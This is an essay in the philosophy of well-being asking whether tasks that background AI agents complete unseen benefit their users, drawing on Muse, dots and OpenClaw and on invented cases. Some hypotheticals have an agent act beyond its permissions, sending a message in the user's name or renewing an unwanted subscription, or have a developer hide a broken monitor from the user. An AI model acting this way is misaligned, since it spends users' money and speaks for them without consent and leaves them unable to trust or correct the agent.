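# Whether tasks that background AI agents complete unseen benefit their users

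## What do background agents do that their users never see?

Do the tasks that an AI agent completes unseen make its user's life go better? This question belongs to the philosophy of well-being, which studies how well a life goes for the person living it. It has become practical because several companies now offer background agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user over time without the user watching. A background agent might pay a bill, pursue a refund, or check a bank account every few hours for signs of fraud. Some of this work ends in an unseen result, which is an outcome that the user never reviews, whether or not its effects reach them.

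Suppose a background agent claims a refund for a user who never learns of it. People can disagree about the facts, such as whether the refund arrived or whether she would have claimed it herself. Two philosophers who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether the refund did her any good, because they hold different views of what a benefit is. Deciding whether unseen tasks benefit users therefore requires both a description of what the agents do and an account of well-being.

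### What people can delegate in late 2026

Meta released Muse, its personal agent, in the United States on September 8, 2026. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, an isolated computer in Meta's cloud with a browser and storage, and users instruct it by text message. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent keeps working after the user closes the app and contacts the user when something changes or when it needs approval, for instance before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Meta advertises tasks such as lowering a bill, getting a better price for a used car and negotiating on the user's behalf. Muse also stores details that a user mentioned only once and can act on them later. Meta provides what it describes as a complete audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do, but the announcement gives no figure for how often users open it.

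Meta's staff were the first to try its agent, Muse. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that they had used it since early 2026, and that letting software run unattended with their inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned." Meta responded by routing everything Muse does on the internet through a second program, Sentinel, which Muse cannot override. Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Sheasha still expects Muse to make mistakes, but fewer and less damaging ones.

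OpenAI followed on September 29, 2026 with agents called dots, first for subscribers to its expensive plans and, from December 2, for those on the cheaper ChatGPT Plus. CBS News reported in *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared handing work to a dot with handing it to a chief of staff. The main difference between dots and ordinary chatbots is that dots look for work unasked. A dot without a task searches the user's connected apps for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, explains that the connections are read-only during this search, so the dot can read an email but cannot send one or change anything. Any action that could affect the user's accounts or share information must then pass a separate check called auto-review.

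In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less. It checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. In another example, the dot catches an unexpected rise in the user's internet bill and looks for a better deal. Riley reports that when an early tester forgot to bill a publication, his dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and waited for his approval before sending it. Ortiz (2026), who had been sceptical of such agents, writes in *Dots opens up* that she set up a dot on her phone, gave it no instructions, and was amazed when it began notifying her about things it had spotted.

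OpenClaw is an agent that anyone can install for free on their own machine. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it, under another name, in November 2025. It can send emails, control a web browser, manage a calendar and work with the user's files, according to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Its background work depends on a mechanism that its developers call the heartbeat. On a regular schedule, without any message from the user, the program starts a turn in which the agent reads a short file of standing instructions, checks whatever the file lists, and may use its tools to follow up. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) notes that the chat window does not display the heartbeat prompt or the tool calls. If nothing needs attention, the agent has to reply with a fixed acknowledgement,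 which OpenClaw may discard. *MacAgentBench* (2026) reproduces the instructions that set this up. An agent that ran such a check every hour would run it 8,760 times in a year, and if nothing needed attention in that time, its user might not see any of the checks.

OpenClaw's standard settings are more cautious with incoming mail. They have the agent summarise it for the user and never reply to it, according to *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), which compares OpenClaw with a commercial assistant, Fo.

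Megan Roszak, an executive coach in San Francisco, told CBS News that she used to skip returning online purchases because it was annoying. Now she hands the returns to Fo, and she got $250 back, according to *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* (November 2026). Fo also booked an appointment with her electric company, which she estimates saved her several phone calls and about 40 minutes. The newsletter writer Jeremy Caplan was testing a dozen agents in October 2026. In one week, they booked train tickets for him and found an important contract he had overlooked, he writes in *How I'm Using AI Agents* (2026).

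These stories are good evidence that the agents can do useful work. But Roszak and Caplan both knew what their agents had done, so their stories are poor evidence about unseen work. Users can't tell a reporter about refunds or mistakes they never noticed.

### How much of the work goes unseen

Current products ask users to approve many actions, so only part of their work is fully unseen. Muse checks with users before sending emails or making purchases, and ChatGPT's Wallet feature completes a purchase only with the user's approval. Users also define what a dot may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), partly through Custom Rules that can block particular kinds of action or require approval for them. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, adds that users must always do some jobs themselves, such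 as changing a password. An activity view shows what a dot is doing in the background and lets the user stop or redirect it. OpenAI tells users to review consequential work because dots can still make mistakes.

Even so, agents can do a good deal out of sight. A dot's read-only research needs no approval for each step, and the user hears only about findings that lead to a message. Muse lets lower-risk tasks proceed if the user has authorised them before (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*), so one permission can cover many later actions. Meta executives told Axios they designed it this way because people who must approve every small action can start approving by reflex, which can make the agent less safe. Because of this reflex, an approval is also weak evidence that the user saw much.

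Approval also comes before the action, so a user may never see the result of a task she approved. In OpenAI's television example, the user approves a refund request before knowing whether the store will pay, or how much. She finds out only if the dot notifies her or she happens to look at her statement.

### Four grades of unseen

"Unseen" covers several situations, which affect well-being in different ways. A report is a message the agent sends to the user about what it did. A log is a record of the agent's actions that the user can open but the agent does not send, such as Muse's audit trail. Developers have a reason not to turn every log entry into a report, since reading or answering each report takes the user's time and disturbs them. Researchers have studied which reports users want, but the grades below concern only what the user actually knows and feels.

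- Summary only: the user reads a report but not the detail behind it. She sees that the agent paid three bills this week and does not look at the amounts or the payees. She knows roughly what happened, and would not know if one of the amounts was wrong.

- Log unopened: the agent sends no report. A log exists, and the user does not open it. She may know in a general way that the agent deals with her bills, but she knows nothing about this one.

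- Felt but untraced: the effects reach the user, and she does not connect them with the agent. She has a little more money at the end of the month, or fewer irritating letters, and puts it down to luck.

- Never known or felt: the user never learns of the result, and it makes no difference to her experience at any time.

A single result can fit more than one description. For example, a log the user never opens may record a payment that left them with more money at the end of the month. The description that fits a result can also change, as when a user opens an old log while looking for something else and finds a refund from the previous spring.

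Results that nobody ever knows about or feels are probably a small share of what agents produce, since most errands involve money or time, and people tend to feel those effects sooner or later. But these results matter more to the argument than their number suggests. With the other grades, someone who thinks the user benefited can point to her relief, her fuller bank account, or the fact that she could have looked. Here none of these is available, so any benefit can come only from the fact that the task was done.

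### What it means for a life to go better

Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, which is narrower than how good or useful that life is overall. A doctor who works herself to exhaustion in an epidemic may do a great deal of good while her own well-being suffers. An agent's work benefits its user in this sense if it improves the user's well-being, so gains to other people count only if they also make the user's own life go better.

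Philosophers distinguish final benefits, which are good for a person in themselves, from instrumental benefits, which are good for a person because of what they lead to. Money is the usual example of an instrumental benefit. Suppose a refund pays for a weekend away with an old friend, which the user has wanted for years and thoroughly enjoys. Nearly everyone will agree that the refund benefited her, but they will disagree about whether the final benefit was the enjoyment, getting what she wanted, or the time spent on a friendship. These three answers correspond to the three main families of theory.

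Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and the absence of suffering are good for a person in themselves. Pleasure here covers any experience that feels good, including quiet ones such as relief. For a hedonist, an unseen result benefits the user only if it makes her life feel better at some time. If the agent saves her a fee and she spends the money on a dinner she enjoys, the saving benefited her even if she never hears of it. The view is attractive because it is hard to see how something could be good for a person if her life would feel exactly the same to her without it. Critics reply that people care about more than how things feel. Most of us would not want a friend who only pretends to like us, however convincingly he does it.

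According to desire theory, a person benefits when what they want comes about. On the simplest version, they benefit even if they never find out, and any pleasure in finding out is extra. A father who wants his daughter to be safe, for example, would not accept a soothing false message as a substitute. The theory also explains why the same errand can be worth a lot to one user and nothing to another, since they may want different things. It leaves more room than hedonism for benefits that nobody notices. But desire theorists disagree about which desires count, because some are bad for the person who has them and others are far removed from that person's life. Some theorists also think the person must be aware that the desire has come true.

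According to objective-list theory, several things, such as knowledge, achievement and friendship, are good for a person whether or not they want them. The lists vary, and many include pleasure. Many of the items seem to require the person's own participation. Nobody can know something on another person's behalf, and it is doubtful that an agent's success in negotiating down a bill counts as its user's achievement. An objective-list theorist will therefore want to know what the user did with the time the agent saved her, and whether it took over anything worth doing herself. The theory fits what parents hope for their children, which is usually more than that they feel good or get their way. The standard objection is that it allows something to be good for a person who is wholly indifferent to it. Critics also ask what qualifies an item for the list.

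### Six cases

The following six invented cases concern one user, Ana, who has given a background agent standing permission to handle her bills, accounts and messages. Except in later variations, Ana receives no report and does not open the log.

- Bill: the agent pays a $120 bill on time. Ana had forgotten about it, and the payment avoids a $35 late fee.

- Refund: the agent recovers $240 that a shop owed Ana. The money goes into an account that she rarely opens.

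- Watch: the agent monitors Ana's accounts for fraud for a year, and nothing happens.

- Neighbour: Ana once hoped that someone would look after an old neighbour. The agent arranges lifts for him, and she never learns of it.

- Birthday: the agent writes to Ana's brother on his birthday, in her name. He takes the message to be from her.

- Subscription: the agent renews a $15-a-month service that Ana no longer wants.

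The sums in Bill and Refund are of the same order as the $250 that Roszak got back. Compared with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, Ana gains $35 in Bill, not $120, because she owed the $120 anyway. The $35 stays in the account she uses every day, so she will probably spend it on something, and she is likely to feel the benefit without tracing it to the agent. Refund involves nearly seven times as much money, but the money is less connected to Ana's life. If she never touches the account, the $240 may do her no good.

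Watch is a stranger case because comparing Ana's year with and without the agent seems to show no benefit. No one tried to defraud her, so her year would have gone the same way without it. The agent protected her against fraud that might have happened, but it is not obvious whether that protection counts as a benefit when no one attempts fraud. Watch is also the closest of the six cases to what the products already do without asking. Monitoring needs only read access, and OpenClaw's discarded acknowledgements are a real counterpart to Ana's year of uneventful checks.

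Neighbour is the clearest example of a result that the user, by stipulation, never knows about or feels. The case is less far-fetched than it looks, since Meta advertises that Muse can act on details a person mentioned once. The lifts plainly benefit the neighbour, but it is harder to say whether they benefit Ana, whose only connection with them is a hope she once had and may have forgotten.

Birthday also involves another person, but here the agent has done something that people normally do for each other themselves. The brother believes that Ana thought of him, and she may not have. If he is warmer the next time they speak, she will feel the effect without knowing the cause. Under Muse's default settings, the agent would have checked with Ana before sending the message, so the case assumes broader permission than those settings give. Refund makes a similar assumption about dots, which in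 OpenAI's example wait for approval before starting a refund request.

The Subscription case is included because agents also make mistakes, or keep doing something after it has stopped being right. Over twelve months the renewals cost Ana $180, three-quarters of what the agent recovered for her in Refund. The law has rules for people who spend money on someone else's behalf, but whether Ana has a legal complaint is a separate question from whether her life goes worse. Her balance is a little lower each month and she does not know why, so she feels this loss no more clearly than the gain in Bill. Anyone who thinks the $35 benefited Ana although she never noticed it should also accept that the $180 harmed her in the same way.

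## Can an unseen result improve the user's experience?

Hedonists can count the $35 that Ana kept in Bill as a benefit even if she never learns that an agent saved it, because a person's life can feel better for reasons they never discover.

### The experience requirement

Hedonists usually accept the broader claim that nothing changes a person's well-being unless it changes their experience. This claim is called the experience requirement, a phrase that Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, credits to the philosopher James Griffin's book *Well-Being* (1986). In *Happiness* (1998), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griffin traced the idea itself to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that nothing made a life better unless it entered consciousness.

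Sidgwick's version could suggest that Ana must be conscious of the agent's payment itself. More recent versions require only a difference in her experience, whatever causes it. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, holds that something can benefit or harm a person only if it affects what it is like for her to have her experiences. Lin (2016), in *How To Use the Experience Machine*, considers pairs of lives that feel exactly the same to the people living them. If the experience requirement is true, two such lives must be equal in well-being. If two lives feel different, the requirement alone doesn't determine which is better. Hedonists compare the pleasure and suffering in each.

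*Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood, 2006) quotes an example from Griffin's 1986 book that is close to Refund in reverse. Someone cheats Griffin out of an inheritance he never expected. Griffin writes that he might never know and still be worse off. A hedonist can agree, as long as the inheritance would have paid for things he enjoyed. His life then feels different from the life he would have had, even if he never learns of the theft. Hedonists need not hold that a person must be aware of a benefit, though some desire theorists do.

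A person's experience can also improve without her noticing. Bramble borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Haybron, in which a refrigerator whines for so long that its owner stops hearing it. When the compressor stops, the owner notices the silence, then a headache, and realises that the noise had been making the day unpleasant. An agent that removed Ana from forty mailing lists might improve her mood in the same way, and she might still say that nothing had changed. Hedonism therefore allows for more unseen benefits than one might expect, though some would be very hard to confirm because Ana's own testimony would be unreliable.

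### Ana's life with and without the agent

Bramble counts an event as benefiting someone if their whole life is better in at least one respect than it would have been without the event. Bramble acknowledges that some philosophers reject this definition, but it suits Ana's cases because it specifies exactly what to compare.

In Bill, without the agent, Ana might miss the due date. The company would add $35 and send a notice, which she would open one evening after work. She would be annoyed with the company and with herself, and she would pay $155, leaving her $35 less to spend that month. With the agent, no notice comes and she keeps the $35. She can't feel relieved at escaping a letter she never knew about, but her evening is more pleasant than it would have been. For a hedonist, that is a benefit even before she spends any of the money.

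The $35 adds to the benefit if she spends it on a dinner that she enjoys and would otherwise have skipped. On Bramble's definition, she is then better off in one respect, even if the food makes her ill for two days. Heathwood distinguishes what is good in itself from what is good all things considered, which depends on whether a person's whole life is better with it than without it. The dinner can therefore be good in itself but bad all things considered.

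Unusually for a hedonist, Bramble thinks that a pleasure that merely repeats earlier ones adds nothing in itself to how well a whole life goes, although it may refresh a person for other things. If Ana spends the $35 on the same takeaway she eats every Friday, his theory may give that pleasure no value in itself. More traditional hedonists would count it, because they add up all the pleasure in a life and subtract the pain. Much of what agents save people is small and recurring, so this disagreement affects many of their results.

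The benefit is less certain in Refund. Suppose the account that Ana rarely opens already held $3,000 when the $240 arrived. Five years later she takes out $1,000 for a holiday. She would have taken out the same amount without the refund, so the only difference is that $2,240 remains in the account instead of $2,000. To benefit from the refund, Ana has to do or feel something that she otherwise wouldn't have. If instead her boiler breaks and a new one costs $3,200, the extra $240 lets her replace it at once, when she might otherwise have spent a cold week arranging a loan.

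If nothing of that kind ever happens and she never spends the $240, she gains nothing from it. Seeing the balance might have made her feel a little safer, but she doesn't look. Her heirs may eventually enjoy the money, but that would benefit them, not her. So on a hedonist view, nobody can tell on the day the refund arrives whether it has done Ana any good. The agent's developer could truthfully report that the agent had recovered $240 for her, but that figure would measure money, not well-being. The $35 in Bill could easily turn out to be worth more to her.

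### Why Neighbour is no benefit to Ana

If the lifts in Neighbour made the old man cheerful enough to stop and chat with Ana, her days would feel slightly different, and a hedonist would count that as a benefit to her. The case excludes any such effect, so if the experience requirement is true, the lifts did not benefit her. A hedonist can still be glad that the agent arranged them, because they made the neighbour's life better.

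Some people find this verdict obvious, and others think it leaves something out. Bramble responds to the doubters that if success or a fulfilled desire could benefit someone without affecting her experience, it could also benefit her after she had died. He thinks nothing can, since we still think of Vincent van Gogh's and Emily Dickinson's lives as unfortunate even though both became hugely admired after their deaths. By this argument, if the lifts could benefit Ana without her feeling them, they could have benefited her just as much if the agent had started them after she died.

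An opponent could reply that posthumous benefits exist but are always too small to have made van Gogh's life a good one. Bramble concedes that this is possible, but he can't think of a principled reason why they should always be so small. Another reply is that only a living person can receive a benefit. Bramble then asks why being alive should matter if experience doesn't. A fairly simple answer is that some goods require a person to be alive. A friendship ends when one of the friends dies, and a person can't go on achieving things after death. Bramble's argument is therefore stronger against someone who thinks fulfilled desires are enough than against someone who values friendship or achievement.

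Van der Deijl gives a different argument for the requirement in *The Sentience Argument for Experientialism about Welfare* (2021). It is plausible that all and only sentient beings, meaning those capable of experience, can fare well or badly. We would expect this if well-being depended entirely on experience. Anyone who thinks well-being can change while experience stays the same has to explain why beings without experience have no well-being. Van der Deijl accepts that rival theories can usually explain this, but thinks they have to accept unattractive commitments to do so. A desire theorist might say that a stone has no well-being because it wants nothing. That seems a reasonable answer, so the argument gives only modest support to the verdict on Neighbour.

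### Does it help to lower a risk that never comes to anything?

In Watch, Ana's year feels the same with or without the monitoring, leaving aside for now any comfort she takes from having the agent. A hedonist therefore has to say the monitoring did her no good, but most people would think she was sensible to have it.

Both judgements can be right, because they concern different things. The expected benefit of monitoring is what it is worth beforehand, averaged over the ways the year might go. The actual benefit is the difference it makes in the year that follows. Let *p* be the chance that someone attempts fraud during the year, *q* the chance that the agent would stop it, *L* the well-being that a successful fraud would cost Ana, and *c* the cost to her of having the agent, including false alarms. Then:

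expected benefit = *p* × *q* × *L* − *c*

The actual benefit is *L* − *c* if someone attempts fraud and the agent stops it. Otherwise it is simply −*c*.

The average benefit can differ greatly from what an individual user gains, as some invented figures show. Suppose that each year one user in a hundred faces an attempted fraud that would cost $2,000, and that the agent stops nine out of ten attempts. Among 1,000 users, ten face an attempt and the agent protects nine of them, saving $18,000 altogether. That averages $18 per user, but nine users save $2,000 each and the other 991, including Ana, save nothing. A hedonist would measure distress and lost enjoyment instead of dollars, but the pattern would be the same.

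One might object that the lower risk was itself good for Ana, since people pay for protection and she would be angry to learn that the agent had been switched off since January, even though no fraud occurred. A hedonist can explain both facts without treating safety as good in itself. People pay for protection because they don't know beforehand whether they will need it, and Ana would be angry because someone had broken a promise and left her exposed to a serious loss. Any anxiety she felt on learning this would be bad for her, but it would come from the discovery. The hedonist's position seems defensible here, although it implies that most successful monitoring benefits only a small minority of the people who have it.

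The comparison also depends on what Ana would have done without an agent. If she would have gone through her statements every Sunday evening, the agent saved her that time, and she benefited even though no fraudster appeared. If she stops looking at her accounts altogether because she has the agent, she may miss errors that it doesn't check for and could end up worse off. To measure the benefit of monitoring, a company would have to find out what its users did before they had the agent.

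### Peace of mind

In Watch, Ana knows only that she gave an agent permission to monitor her accounts, but knowing this may make her worry less all year. Less worry is a benefit on any hedonist view, and she doesn't need to read a report or open a log to get it.

Ana's peace of mind depends on what she believes, and her belief may be false. In Heathwood's theory of pleasure, to be pleased that something is the case is to want it for its own sake and to believe that it is the case. The belief doesn't have to be true. His example is Al Gore, who was delighted for a time that he had won the 2000 American presidential election, though he had not.

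Suppose Ana's agent loses access to her bank in March and nobody notices. In April she feels just as safe as she would have felt with a working agent. If a thief empties her account in October, her experience first differs when a shop refuses her card. Without a theft that year, her experience is the same as it would have been with a working agent, so a hedonist must conclude that the broken agent did her just as much good. The working agent is still the better choice beforehand, because its expected benefit is higher.

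Psychologists have found that something like this relief can come before anyone has completed the task. In *Consider it done!* (2011), Masicampo and Baumeister reported several studies in which they reminded participants of unfulfilled goals. Participants then had intrusive thoughts while reading something unrelated, thought more readily of words connected with the goals, and did worse on anagrams. These effects disappeared when the researchers let participants make specific plans for their goals, even though the goals were still unfulfilled.

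Handing a task to an agent resembles making a plan, because it settles how the task will get done. Delegation could plausibly reduce intrusive thoughts too, but the participants were planning what they would do themselves, so the result may not carry over. Masicampo and Baumeister also found that the effect depended on how earnest the plans were. The people who later carried out their plans were the ones who had stopped having intrusive thoughts. If delegation works similarly, a user who only half trusts her agent might keep thinking about the bill.

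A further difficulty for a hedonist is that the studies measured thoughts and performance, and the effect did not seem to require changes in emotion. The experiments don't establish that fewer intrusive thoughts make an afternoon more pleasant, though that may well be true.

Better evidence about feelings comes from research on people who pay to avoid chores. In *Buying time promotes happiness*, Whillans and colleagues (2017) surveyed 6,271 people in the United States, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands, and found that those who spent money on time-saving services were more satisfied with their lives. Satisfied people may just be more willing to spend money this way, so the researchers also ran an experiment. Sixty adults spent $40 on saving time one weekend and $40 on a material purchase on another, according to the University of British Columbia's *Using money to buy time linked to increased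 happiness*. When the researchers phoned them after each purchase to ask about their emotions, participants reported more positive emotion after buying time (MPR News, *Need a happiness boost?*, 2017).

This was a small experiment with one purchase of each kind, and the participants knew what they had bought. It compared saving time with shopping, so it doesn't show how much better people felt than if they had spent nothing. The survey result seems to hold across incomes. In *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age*, Whillans and colleagues combined six studies with more than 4,000 respondents and found no evidence that income or wealth changed the link between buying time and life satisfaction, though the studies weren't designed to test this. In her dissertation, *Exchanging cents for seconds* (2017), Whillans found that part of the benefit came from feeling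 less pressed for time, and that guilt could undermine the benefit. In *Want to be happier?* (2017), Whillans and Dunn therefore urged readers not to think of time-saving services as the lazy option.

Few people pay to save time, even when they can. Only 2% of 98 working adults said they would use a $40 windfall to save time, and almost half of 850 millionaires reported spending nothing on outsourcing tasks they disliked, according to the University of British Columbia. An agent that does chores unasked might therefore give people a benefit they would not have bought for themselves.

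But an agent can only free time that its user would otherwise have spent, as it did for the executive coach who saved about 40 minutes of phone calls. Ana had forgotten the bill and was not chasing the refund, so the agent saved her at most the few minutes that the late notice would have taken. An agent that finds its own tasks will often do things that its user would never have done. Such work can save money, but the research on buying time is little evidence that it makes anyone happier. It may also bring little peace of mind, because the user wasn't worrying about those tasks.

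### When a deceived user feels the same as a well-served one

The broken agent illustrates the main objection to hedonism. Suppose two users have equally calm and pleasant years, each believing that an agent is watching over her money. One is right, but the other's agent has never worked. Its developer knows this, and by luck nothing has gone wrong. Many people would say the deceived user is worse off, even if she never finds out, but a hedonist has to say the two are equally well off.

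The best-known objection of this kind is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that more matters to us than how our lives feel. Hawkins thinks asking people to choose is a poor test, because they might refuse for fear of a malfunction, or because they want to know what happens to those they love whether or not knowing is good for them.

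She prefers a version she adapts from the philosopher Roger Crisp. Molly lives a wonderful life to the age of 100. Her twin Polly spends those 100 years in a machine, with experiences identical to Molly's, and never knows it. Nobody has to choose between the two lives, and we can ask whether Molly's life was better for her. Lin also favours comparing lives that feel identical. He concludes that the experience machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism, though not a decisive one.

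Bramble replies that such deceptions are much harder to carry out than philosophers suppose. He discusses a businessman whose family secretly despises him. He argues that no family could pretend so well for years, and that the man would miss some of the pleasures of being loved, even if he never worked out why. This is persuasive about families, but it doesn't help much with agents. A person's contact with her family is constant and full of small signals, whereas a working fraud monitor and a broken one are equally silent until a fraud occurs.

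Heathwood's reply applies better here. He accepts that a deceived person's well-being may be high, and suggests that we judge her life unfavourably because it does poorly on other scales, such as dignity or achievement. A hedonist can likewise say that the developer wronged the deceived user and took a risk with her money, without saying that her life went worse. This may be enough if our unease is about how she was treated, but it won't satisfy those who feel that her life itself lacked something.

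Recent AI has revived interest in the dispute. In *It's Good to Be Loved*, a talk about chatbots, Tiberius discusses the view that a person's well-being can't change unless their experience does. She argues that this view is harder to reject than philosophers have assumed, although she thinks there is a way to reject it.

Heathwood also describes how a hedonist could concede this point by valuing a pleasure more when what the person is pleased about is true. Ana's peace of mind would then be worth more if her agent works than if it's broken. The hedonist would be giving up the experience requirement, since Ana's well-being would depend on something she can't feel. This change still wouldn't make Neighbour a benefit to her, because she takes no pleasure in the lifts.

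The philosopher L. W. Sumner's view is similarly lopsided. As Hawkins explains, Sumner identifies well-being with happiness that doesn't depend on false information and rests on the person's own values. On this view, people can be worse off than they think but never better off, so a hidden failure in Watch could lower Ana's well-being, but a hidden success in Neighbour could not raise it.

So someone can reject hedonism because of the deceived user and still deny that Neighbour does Ana any good. Hawkins points out that Polly's life might be worse than Molly's either because the world isn't as Polly wants it to be or because she doesn't know the truth about her own life. If the reason is Polly's ignorance, the lifts don't help Ana, who doesn't know about them either. They could benefit Ana only if it matters that the world is as she hoped, whether or not she knows it.

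## Does getting what you want benefit you if you never learn of it?

Desire theory gives a simple reason to think the lifts in Neighbour benefited Ana. She hoped that someone would look after the old man, and now someone does. Whether this benefits her depends on which desires count and whether she has to know that hers has come true.

### The theory without restrictions

*Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* (Lukas 2010) sets out the simplest version of desire satisfactionism in three claims. In these claims, *p* stands for anything that might be so, such as that the neighbour gets a lift when he needs one.

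- If Ana wants *p* and *p* is so, this is good for her in itself. If she wants *p* and *p* is not so, this is bad for her in itself.
- The size of the benefit or harm equals the strength of the desire.
- The value of a life, or of part of a life, is the sum of these benefits and harms.

None of these claims involves belief, knowledge or feeling. A desire comes true if the world is as the person wants it to be. If Ana wants the neighbour to get help, and her desire has a strength of 4, her life is better by 4 if he gets help and worse by 4 if he doesn't, whether or not she hears about it.

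Lukas sees this breadth as the theory's main attraction. He borrows a case from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which a woman called Judy spends thirty years building up an institution. A month before her death it collapses in disgrace, and her friends hide this from her. Although her life never felt worse to her, many people think the collapse made it worse. A hedonist has to deny this, but the unrestricted theory implies it, because the things she wanted most did not come about.

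Nearly all desire theorists hold that getting what you want benefits you only if you want it for its own sake, a restriction that matters a good deal for errands. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. It snows, but she has had to cancel her trip, so the snow does her no good.

Few people want to pay a bill for its own sake. Ana might want, for its own sake, to be someone who pays her debts on time, but otherwise she wants the bill paid so that she can keep her money for other things. Most of the benefit in the Bill case therefore comes later, when she spends the $35 on something she wants. Desire theory and hedonism treat money in much the same way, but they disagree about results that never affect the user's experience.

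### Parfit's stranger

The best-known objection to the unrestricted theory comes from Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*. He imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again. Later the stranger does recover, and Parfit never hears of it. On the unrestricted theory the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible. (Later writers put the two men on a train.)

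Philosophers call a desire like this a remote desire, because it is about something that seems to lie outside the person's life. In an even stranger example, the philosopher Shelly Kagan imagines being a fan of prime numbers and hoping that the number of atoms in the universe is prime. If it is, the unrestricted theory implies that he is better off.

Neighbour has the same structure as Parfit's case. Ana wants something for another person, it happens, and neither the news nor any effect of it reaches her. She does know the neighbour, and her own agent arranged the lifts because of something she once said, but it isn't obvious that either fact makes his journeys a benefit to her. In Bill, her desires concern her own debts and money, and she keeps the $35 and will spend it. So someone who agrees with Parfit about the stranger can still say that Ana benefited in Bill.

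### Only desires about one's own life

Parfit's remedy is to count only desires about one's own life, a view he calls the Success Theory. On this view, events can still benefit or harm a person who never learns of them. Parfit imagines an exile who wants his children's lives to go well but can no longer communicate with them. If an avalanche kills one of them without his knowledge, Parfit says, this is not bad for the exile. But if he also tried hard to be a good parent, and his children's lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, then his own life has failed in a way he cared about. This is bad for him even though he will never know. Parfit thinks it would be just as bad for him if their lives went badly after his death.

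On this view, whether the lifts in Neighbour benefited Ana depends on what she hoped for. If she hoped that someone would look after the old man, her desire was about him, and the lifts did not benefit her. If she wanted to be a good neighbour herself, her desire was about her own life, but it is doubtful that the lifts fulfilled it, since she only gave an agent a general permission. Similarly, in Birthday, Ana may want her brother to feel remembered or may want to be a sister who remembers him, and the agent's message can bring about only the first.

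Parfit says that under the Success Theory, if he strongly wants other people not to deceive him, it is bad for him when they do, even if he never finds out. If the deceived user has the same desire, she is worse off with a fraud monitor that has never worked than with a real one, although both feel the same to her.

The main difficulty is saying which desires are about one's own life, which Parfit admits may be unclear. Lukas points out that Parfit could have wanted to live in a world where the stranger recovers, which sounds like a desire about his own life. Parfit's answer to this kind of objection is that when he cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where someone later cut his cheek, but nothing has happened to Confucius. Similarly, wanting to live in a world where the stranger recovers is only a roundabout way of wanting the stranger to recover.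 This answer seems right, though it assumes we already have some sense of what belongs to a life.

Heathwood objects, more seriously, that the restriction excludes too much. Some fans want their team to win as much as they want anything for themselves, and it seems odd to say that a victory does them no good.

Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, argues that it also counts too many satisfied desires as benefits. An author under a repressive regime has spent years on a manuscript and wants above all for others in his field to read it. A friend smuggles it abroad and publishes it to acclaim, but the author never finds out. His desire is about his own life, yet Forrester thinks he gains nothing. I don't think this settles the matter, because anyone who thinks the hidden collapse made Judy's life worse has a reason to think the hidden success made the author's life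 better.

### Accepting a very small benefit

Lukas accepts the conclusion that Parfit found implausible. He holds that the stranger's recovery does benefit Parfit, but so slightly that we mistake the benefit for none. Each of us has perhaps millions of desires over a lifetime, and most of the strong ones concern our own bodies, work, families and friends. A mild wish about a stranger is very weak by comparison. But Parfit did care a little whether the man recovered, and Lukas thinks that is enough for a slight benefit.

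One reason to resist this is the idea, which Kagan finds very plausible, that nothing can benefit a person without changing her body or mind. Lukas replies that well-being belongs to a person's life, which includes more than her body and mind. A thorough biographer would record what she wanted and whether it came about. This is persuasive about Judy's institution but less so about the number of atoms in the universe, which few biographers would check.

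In *Hidden Desires*, Yu (2022) finds a weakness in Lukas's appeal to small numbers. Suppose Parfit likes meeting strangers and forms a strong desire about each one's life, and all these desires come true without his knowledge. Lukas has to say that Parfit benefits a great deal, which still seems wrong.

Background agents could make this invented case real. Suppose Ana is kind and often says she hopes things work out for people she meets. Over ten years, her agent acts on 500 of these remarks, arranging things like lifts and references, and she never hears about any of it. If we simply add up her fulfilled desires, the 500 favours might benefit Ana more than all the money the agent saves her. The favours would be very good for those people, but it is hard to believe that they would make Ana's own life go much better. I therefore doubt that smallness fully explains Parfit's case.

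### A hidden desire to know

Yu adds to Lukas's explanation that when we want something, we usually also want to know whether it has happened. In Parfit's case, this second desire goes unfulfilled. If his desire for the stranger's recovery has a strength of 5 and his desire to know about it has a strength of 3, the recovery gives him a net benefit of 5 − 3 = 2. Had he heard the news, the benefit would have been 5 + 3 = 8. Yu argues that the recovery does benefit Parfit, but that his unfulfilled desire to know keeps us from noticing most of the benefit.

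The size of the benefit then depends on how much the person wants to know. Someone who doesn't care about knowing gets the full 5, and someone who would prefer not to know gets more. Yu finds it hard to imagine a realistic person who wants something but has no wish to know whether it has happened. People who delegate chores may be examples, since many want their bills paid on time and would be happy never to hear about a payment unless it failed. On Yu's account, these users can gain more from an unseen payment than a user who is anxious to know about it.

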